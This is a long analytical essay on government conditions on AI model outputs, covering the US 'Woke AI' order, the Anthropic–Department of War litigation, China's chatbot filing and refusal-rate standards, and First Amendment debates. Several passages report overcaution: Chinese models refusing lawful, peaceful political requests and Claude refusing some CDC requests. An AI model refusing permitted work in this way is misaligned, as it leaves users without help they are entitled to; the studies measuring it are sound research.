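On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if they follow two principles.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids it to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

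The order's definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex and using concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The order names no comparable idea from the political right.

The White House Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules in a memorandum of 11 December 2025. Agencies had to write both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They also had to collect documents from the seller, such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of how it built and tested the model. Users had to be able to report answers that broke the principles. Under the July order, if an agency ends a contract because the model breaks the principles and the seller does not fix it in a reasonable time, the seller must pay to remove the model.

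The order told the budget office to write guidance that allows for technical limits and isn't too prescriptive. A seller can partly satisfy the neutrality principle through disclosure, such as by showing the agency its system prompt, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* notes that the guidance may also exempt national security systems.

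### Whether an official can apply neutrality without taking a side

The order gives three examples of the bias it objects to, and some are harder to judge than others. An image generator had drawn the Founding Fathers and Vikings with the wrong race or sex, which an official can check against the historical record without holding any opinion about diversity. Another model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. An official can detect this by changing one word in the request and comparing the answers. A third model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find that answer absurd, but it is a moral judgement, so an official who marks it wrong is penalising an opinion.

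Comparing matched requests is the most promising neutral test, because it checks only whether a model treats similar people or parties alike. It works badly where the facts favour one side. A model that gave equal weight to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would pass the test while being inaccurate. Somebody must also choose which requests to match. The American Security Council Education Foundation made a similar choice when it divided a year of CBS news into three categories, and it found a bias against its own view.

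The order's list of named concepts is a bigger problem. A model that is asked whether systemic racism explains a gap in wages makes a contested judgement whether it answers "partly" or "no". A seller who reads the order knows which answer might lose it a contract. Trump showed a preference for one side at the signing, when he described the target as "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). That weakens a possible defence of the order, that its general words cover dogmas of every kind and that it used DEI as the example because the known failures involved DEI.

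Days after the signing, the Brennan Center predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The budget office's memorandum is milder than that prediction suggests, since an agency can mostly comply by collecting paperwork. But the words "truthful" and "ideological" leave officials free to apply it much more strictly.

### State laws and "truthful outputs"

On the day of the budget office's memorandum, Trump signed another order attacking state laws on AI. It objected to laws that require models to alter their "truthful outputs", and its main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which aimed to stop AI systems from treating people unfairly in decisions about things like jobs and loans. The order said this law might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

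Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered burdensome. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state requirement to change truthful outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the commission enforces.

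The argument has some force for a chatbot that answers factual questions. It is weaker for a system that scores job applicants, because a score is a prediction about someone's future work, and a law that limits how an employer uses the score doesn't make anyone state a falsehood.

Together, the two orders object to a state changing a model's answers but approve of a federal agency doing so. The July order defends this difference by saying that officials should be slow to control how AI models work "in the private marketplace" but have a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The distinction is real, since Colorado's law applied to companies whether or not they sold anything to the state. It also counts against any future federal licence that includes the July conditions, because a licence would regulate the private marketplace, which the order says the government should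 hesitate to do.

### What a buyer may demand

A company that is refused a licence cannot sell to anybody, but a company turned down by one buyer can still sell the same product to everyone else. A buyer also wants the product for a particular job. A tax agency, for example, may want a chatbot that discusses only tax, and few people would call that censorship of the developer's views on abortion.

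The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning broadly in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Federal rules barred staff at grant-funded family-planning projects from advising patients about abortion or referring them for one. Clinics and doctors argued that this was viewpoint discrimination, since the same staff could discuss childbirth, but they lost 5–4. The majority held that the government had "merely chosen to fund one activity to the exclusion of the other". A clinic could still advise patients about abortion if it kept that work separate from the funded project and paid for it with other money.

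The Supreme Court set the limit in a 2013 case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. Congress had given money to private groups to fight HIV abroad, on condition that each group adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups did not want to endorse prostitution but feared that the pledge would drive away the people they were trying to help. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. It distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control what the recipient says outside the programme. The pledge reached outside the programme because a policy applies to the whole organisation, so a group could not adopt it for the government's work and stay neutral elsewhere.

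Under these two cases, a neutrality condition on the chatbot an agency uses is probably lawful, even if the condition favours one side. A rule requiring a company to drop its views on systemic racism, or to change the model it sells to the public, before bidding for federal work would probably be unlawful. But developers train one model at great expense and sell it to everybody, so if a company adjusts its training to please the government, private customers get the adjusted answers too, even though no official has demanded that.

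Sellers can sometimes avoid this by making a separate version. Anthropic did so with Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, which had looser terms of use than its public models. But a separate version costs money, and a small developer might give everyone the government's version. Courts have not settled whether a condition breaks the 2013 rule when it reaches other customers through a seller's ordinary business decisions.

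A second limit is on the government's reasons for rejecting a contractor. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who criticised the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for such criticism, as it protects public employees, although courts must weigh the speech against the government's interest in getting its work done. So an agency can decline to hire a company for many reasons, but generally not because the company criticised it.

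### The two uses Anthropic refused

The military's dispute with Anthropic tested both limits. The dispute did not concern the July order's principles, although the word "woke" came up in it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). After an 18-month review, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it agreed a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

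In the autumn of 2025 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

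The department understandably did not want a supplier to decide in the middle of an operation which lawful orders its software would carry out. According to the department, Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officers telephoned for permission, which would not have resolved this concern. However, the restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

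Both sides took the argument to the press. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said he would otherwise declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress designed to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

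At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump wrote that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would never dictate how the military fought, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

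### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She ruled without a trial because she thought the important facts were undisputed. She applied the same three-part test that ABC later met in its suit against the FCC. The First Amendment strongly protects Anthropic's public criticism, which concerned the limits on government use of a powerful technology. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary speaker, so the remaining question was whether Anthropic's speech had caused them.

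Her best evidence came from the government's own documents. The only analysis behind the label was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company's "risk level escalated" during the talks, partly because Anthropic had begun to act "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memorandum on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the label. Two days later, he told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

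The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. Lin rejected this because the legal test is what the government would have done, not what it could have done. She noted that the military had accepted the same restrictions for two years without complaint. Government lawyers had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin concluded from this that signing would not have protected the company.

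That inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning. Hegseth issued his ultimatum two days before Amodei's public refusal, and Anthropic could have avoided the consequences by signing. Lin also read the complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the department as being about publicity. Trump wrote that the company was trying to make the military obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. A department can also depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it, so the threat to use the Defense Production Act does not prove bad faith, as she suggests it does.

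Her conclusion is much stronger for the wider measures. A refused contract term for weapons and surveillance cannot explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, had to stop using Claude, and still less why a firm that sold the army boots could not use Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The ban had the effect of a licensing decision, since it would have controlled Anthropic's sales to private companies. In 1941 the FCC similarly used its power over stations to regulate the networks.

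For this reason Lin declined to apply *Umbehr*'s more lenient test for contractors, and added that Anthropic would win under that test too. She stressed that the military remained free to choose another supplier. She did not decide whether the measures were also viewpoint discrimination.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the label, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin blocked the measures in March, so most of that loss never happened. But trade associations told her that other contractors feared the same treatment.

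### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Hegseth's other determination relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit could review it. In April that court refused to suspend the determination while the case went on. It compared the danger of judges managing military technology during a war with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the determination by two votes to one.

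In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the D.C. Circuit majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. A recent dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

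On speech, Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". That describes Anthropic's speech more narrowly than Lin did. Anthropic had supported regulation for years while winning military contracts, so there was little reason to think the department was punishing it for that general view. Lin was concerned with Anthropic's public criticism, in January and February, of the department's own demand. Michael's memorandum expressly mentioned that criticism.

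The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. On the operation abroad, she found that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role, and that Amodei had then assured the department that the company had no objection.

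| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military purchasing law that Congress passed in 2010 | The supply chain act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and the label under the 2010 law | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Main cause | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
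| Notice to Anthropic | It should have come before the penalty | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

Separating the measures resolves part of the conflict, because a court can consistently allow the military to keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid the President to ban it everywhere else. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, made a similar distinction, arguing that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracts. But the courts still disagree about why Hegseth acted on 3 March, and separating the measures does not settle that because he signed both determinations in the same dispute and for largely the same reasons.

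Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued against Lin for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it does not explain why the department also needed the label.

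### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of the 2018 act, not on First Amendment grounds. The act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority relied on dictionary definitions and read "manipulate" as controlling a system skilfully, with or without a bad motive. Henderson thought the words around "manipulate" showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) compares the two readings closely, though the CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

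She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and publishes a policy on permitted uses. The department could therefore find grounds to exclude almost any of them, and choose to exclude only those that had annoyed it. The act also requires the Secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do. But those findings are hard to challenge if judges defer heavily to the military, and a company that suspects retaliation would have to prove it even though the official could readily give a lawful reason.

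Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the military can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

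## China's registration rules for chatbots

Chinese officials routinely make a chatbot's release depend on its political answers, which American officials have not done, so far as the public record shows. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises censorship of the Chinese internet, tests chatbots before the public can use them. Its authority comes mainly from rules it issued with six other agencies in July 2023, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

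### The Interim Measures

Article 4 requires chatbots and other generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of virtues that includes patriotism and harmony, but also democracy and freedom. The list alone would settle few cases, but the article also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Its other duties, such as preventing discrimination and respecting privacy and copyright, would look familiar in other countries.

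A company is legally responsible for what its chatbot produces. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model (for example, by retraining it) and report the matter. Officials may inspect the service and ask where the training data came from, and they can suspend a company that refuses to correct a breach. The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a university builds for its own research.

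The April 2023 draft was stricter, requiring "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final text only requires companies to take effective measures to improve these qualities in their training data. Developers could evidently bargain over the technical requirements, but the political prohibitions remained.

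### Filing before launch

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers almost every public chatbot. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing, describes a process more demanding than paperwork.

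The company submits a report on its own tests, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives regulators accounts that they, or possibly contractors, use to question the model. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always try again, though some may repeat the process for a long time. The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot count the models that officials have held back.

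Scholars disagree about whether this filing is a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Practice may have varied, since the lawyers described procedures that kept changing. But where officials can withhold permission to launch, the filing works as a licence.

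By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filings, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which run on models that have already filed, had registered separately with local offices. A year earlier the totals were 611 and 306, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Foreign companies also take part. Apple completed a filing to offer its AI features on tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

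### How a political condition becomes a pass mark

A government standards committee called TC260 drafts the technical rules that, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), turn political priorities into measurable obligations. The current standard for chatbots took effect on 1 November 2025. An English translation is available in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft the standard. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction says it supports filing and testing.

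An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are listed as violations of socialist values and nearly repeat the prohibitions in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover such things as trade secrets, defamation and unreliable medical information. The company prepares three sets of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Questions to prepare | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
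| Safe answers | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500, covering the political and discrimination risks | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs | At least 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

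For the first test, people check one sample of answers and software checks another, and at least 90 per cent of each must pass. The standard also bars a company from collecting training data from a source if a random check finds that more than 5 per cent of the source's content is "illegal and unhealthy". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

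The third test matters most for viewpoint control because it requires a chatbot to discuss China's political system without harming the national image. Without this test, a company could comply by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. The test puts pressure on the company to supply an approved account, not just to avoid the topic.

The percentages depend on judgments such as whether an answer harms the national image, and the standard leaves the company to write the procedure for making them. The company also writes the questions. If it writes only the minimum number, as few as 50 of the 2,000 general questions and 20 of the 500 that a model must refuse could be about separatism. A model that mishandled all of them and did everything else correctly would probably still pass. The regulators' own questions, which they do not publish, are therefore likely to be the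 harder test.

This uncertainty gives companies a reason to do more than the written minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024 that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of those concerned political ideology and criticism of the party. Both ranges are at least ten times the present minimum. However, CSET, in its introduction to the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so fast.

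### Measurements of political refusals

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked and events that its censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

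Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. These models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

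Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more careful design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government to set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and recommended official channels.

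The Chinese models refused 33 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion and 60 per cent of those that tried to organise other people. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Three of the four could tell such criticism from organising about 95 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them to classify it, so the refusals did not come from confusing the two.

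The 86 per cent figure does not describe what a user in China would see. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because 23 per cent of the Chinese answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting those answers as refusals widened the gap again, but it remained smaller than in English. Refusal rates also leave out slanted answers. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that models from ten companies with links to China subtly steered users towards official narratives on subjects such as religion and culture.

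### Rules, training data and caution

A Chinese model may avoid a subject because of the filing rules, the text it learned from, or its developer's caution. Training data has some influence. Censors have removed much of what Chinese people wrote about protests, and state media fill some of the gap. American models learn from Chinese text too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's line when questioned in Chinese than in English.

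Training data explains tone better than it explains refusals. Pan and Xu found that every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If training data were the main cause of refusals, the language of the question should matter more than the developer's country. A model that had never read about a protest would also be more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline.

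Commercial or technical differences do not explain much either, since the gap between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions. But companies seem to adapt to their audience. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed from those aimed at domestic users (*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, 2026).

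Caution is harder to separate from the rules, because vague rules with serious penalties are a good reason to be cautious. Some caution exists without them, though. The American models in the 2026 experiment refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country, perhaps because their developers worried about the safety of users in China. If American models show what happens without Chinese rules, about 40 points of the Chinese models' 62-point gap between the two kinds of request remain to be explained. This estimate is rough because the two groups of models differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues do not try to divide the effect between regulation, training data and ordinary safety training.

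ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is weak evidence that the rules led to more refusals, because it comes from a single model, and Pan and Xu note that the model's academic origins might explain the difference. They say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

The regulator's reports are better evidence of cause. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies, including 360, improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content. The rules therefore changed some companies' systems, but nobody can yet say how much of the measured refusal rate is due to the rules.

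### Programme schedules and question banks

The FRC judged a radio station by its whole schedule, usually at licence renewal, and the FRC's defenders could say that no official had checked a script in advance. The CAC can question a chatbot before the public uses it, and can put the same questions to every competitor. In 1927 the FRC struggled to compare 732 stations. The Chinese system has accepted more filings than that, and the number doubled in a year, so a government can evidently test and enforce output conditions on a large scale without stopping an industry's growth.

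Compliance also gets cheaper, because Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller companies, as Ryan and colleagues found. Little in the testing method depends on Chinese politics. An official could replace the list of socialist values with the concepts named in the American order against "woke AI" and keep the question bank, the random sample and the pass mark.

China already had a censorship system that made companies responsible for what appeared on their services, and the Interim Measures extended it to chatbots. China's rules therefore do not show that a country with independent courts would do the same. A Chinese developer cannot ask an independent judge to strike down Article 4, whereas ABC persuaded one to stop the FCC's review of its licences. Still, independent courts do not always protect a speaker from a licensor. Robert Shuler's church had a full appeal in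 1932, and the judges let the FRC close its station.

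## Which AI conditions the First Amendment would allow

A US court hearing a challenge to a condition on an AI model would have to decide whether the condition restricts speech, whether the looser rules for broadcasting apply to AI, and how strong a justification the government needs. No court has yet ruled on a general licence for AI models, so lawyers argue from cases about newspapers, cable television, social media and computer code.

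### Readers' rights and developers' choices

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so lawyers who want courts to protect its answers usually rely on the rights of the people who read them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, lists eight U.S. Supreme Court decisions that support a right to receive information. At a discussion hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans have a right to read. One of the eight decisions, from 1965, struck down a law under which the Post Office held back a Chinese magazine until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the American reader's rights, not the foreign publisher's. In a 1959 case, it threw out a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because a bookseller liable for every book would stock only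 those he had checked, and his customers would lose access to the rest. Barthold argues that a developer liable for every output would restrict its model in the same way.

But human beings wrote the magazine, the book and Aristotle's works, and Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone else's right to speak. Readers' rights can also support regulation. In *Red Lion* the Court put listeners first to uphold duties on radio stations. Barthold quotes that opinion on the public's right to ideas, but he leaves the case off his list and calls its scarcity reasoning "poppycock". A court that accepted his principle would still have to decide whether a particular rule helps or harms readers.

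His other argument, about developers, rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited large social media platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform which selects and ranks posts by its own standards makes expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does. Barthold says developers do the same when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse. When Google's image generator drew Vikings of the wrong race, people blamed Google for the message until it changed the system. Barthold wrote this at TechFreedom and has since joined NetChoice, the trade group that brought the *Moody* case.

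*Moody* did not settle the question for chatbots. The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a concurrence whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Barthold responds by citing a 1995 case in which the Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade, even though they let in many groups without editing their messages. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because the groups in the parade were made up of people with their own messages.

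### Answers without a speaker

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein took the opposite view in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models. They argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that a chatbot's answers are not messages from anyone. Developers design chatbots to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, or say that Paul was the best Beatle, without passing on an OpenAI engineer's opinion. They therefore treat a model as a tool that people use to express themselves. Courts protect such tools, but less strongly than speech.

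This argument is stronger when the subject is rootworms than when it is abortion. Nobody at OpenAI has to take a position on rootworms, but a developer's guidelines on contested political questions reflect a choice about what to tell people. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who was on the same panel as Barthold, thought some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not. If so, a developer's First Amendment claim is strongest on the subjects where an official would most like to interfere.

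The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned that without First Amendment protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. The three scholars would prevent such a ban by protecting the people who use the chatbots, so their remaining dispute with Barthold is over how much protection chatbots' answers get on less political subjects.

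### Computer code and model weights

A licence might also restrict the release of a model's weights. The closest cases concern software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence, which the State Department refused. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. It expressly did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the opinion is not binding, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

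Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are more like object code. A programmer can read a short program and understand it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. He borrows fellow law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to show how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

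Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that people cannot read the data on a CD-ROM either, yet nobody doubts that it can contain speech. He says a language model's weights encode a view of the world that depends on what its makers trained it on. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. He argues that a law on the size or release of language models must therefore pass strict scrutiny.

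Paradis is right that people's inability to read model weights does not settle whether the First Amendment protects them. But a disc reproduces a particular film, whereas one set of weights can be used to produce arguments on both sides of any issue. His best point is that a developer who deliberately built a conservative or socialist model would be making an editorial choice. Most frontier models are not built that way, and most of their users never handle the weights. A court will therefore probably allow a neutral rule on releasing weights, with an exception when the developer is making a political point. Even courts that treated code as speech have allowed some regulation of it. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that a program for decoding DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

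### Garcia and later rulings

The first well-known ruling on chatbot output was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway let most of them go ahead, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

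Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words and declined only to hold, at that early stage, that the words were protected speech. News and legal summaries often overstate this as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech. Garcia's lawyers had argued that speech needs a human speaker. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, they relied on an old case in which an appeals court held that a talking cat named Blackie was not a person and so had no right to free speech. The comparison leaves out the users' right to receive speech, since nobody in the cat's case claimed a right to hear it. The parties in *Garcia* later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

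Courts have since reached different conclusions. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* reports that a Georgia state court suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disagrees with the decision, reports that the judge treated blocking content as protected speech but not recommending it. If courts applied that distinction to chatbots, the First Amendment might protect a model's refusals but not its answers. That would let officials regulate what a model says, which is more dangerous than letting them regulate what it refuses to say. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack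 that killed her husband at Florida State University. She was still contesting that defence in October, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The appeals courts will probably protect at least a chatbot's answers on public affairs. *Chiles*, the 2026 case about talk therapy, supports this prediction because the Supreme Court refused to let Colorado avoid the First Amendment by calling a counsellor's words treatment. Calling a chatbot's words a product would be similar. A court could also accept the readers' claim without deciding whether the developer has one, which would be easier for a judge who dislikes the idea of machine speech.

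### Whether the broadcast exception could reach AI

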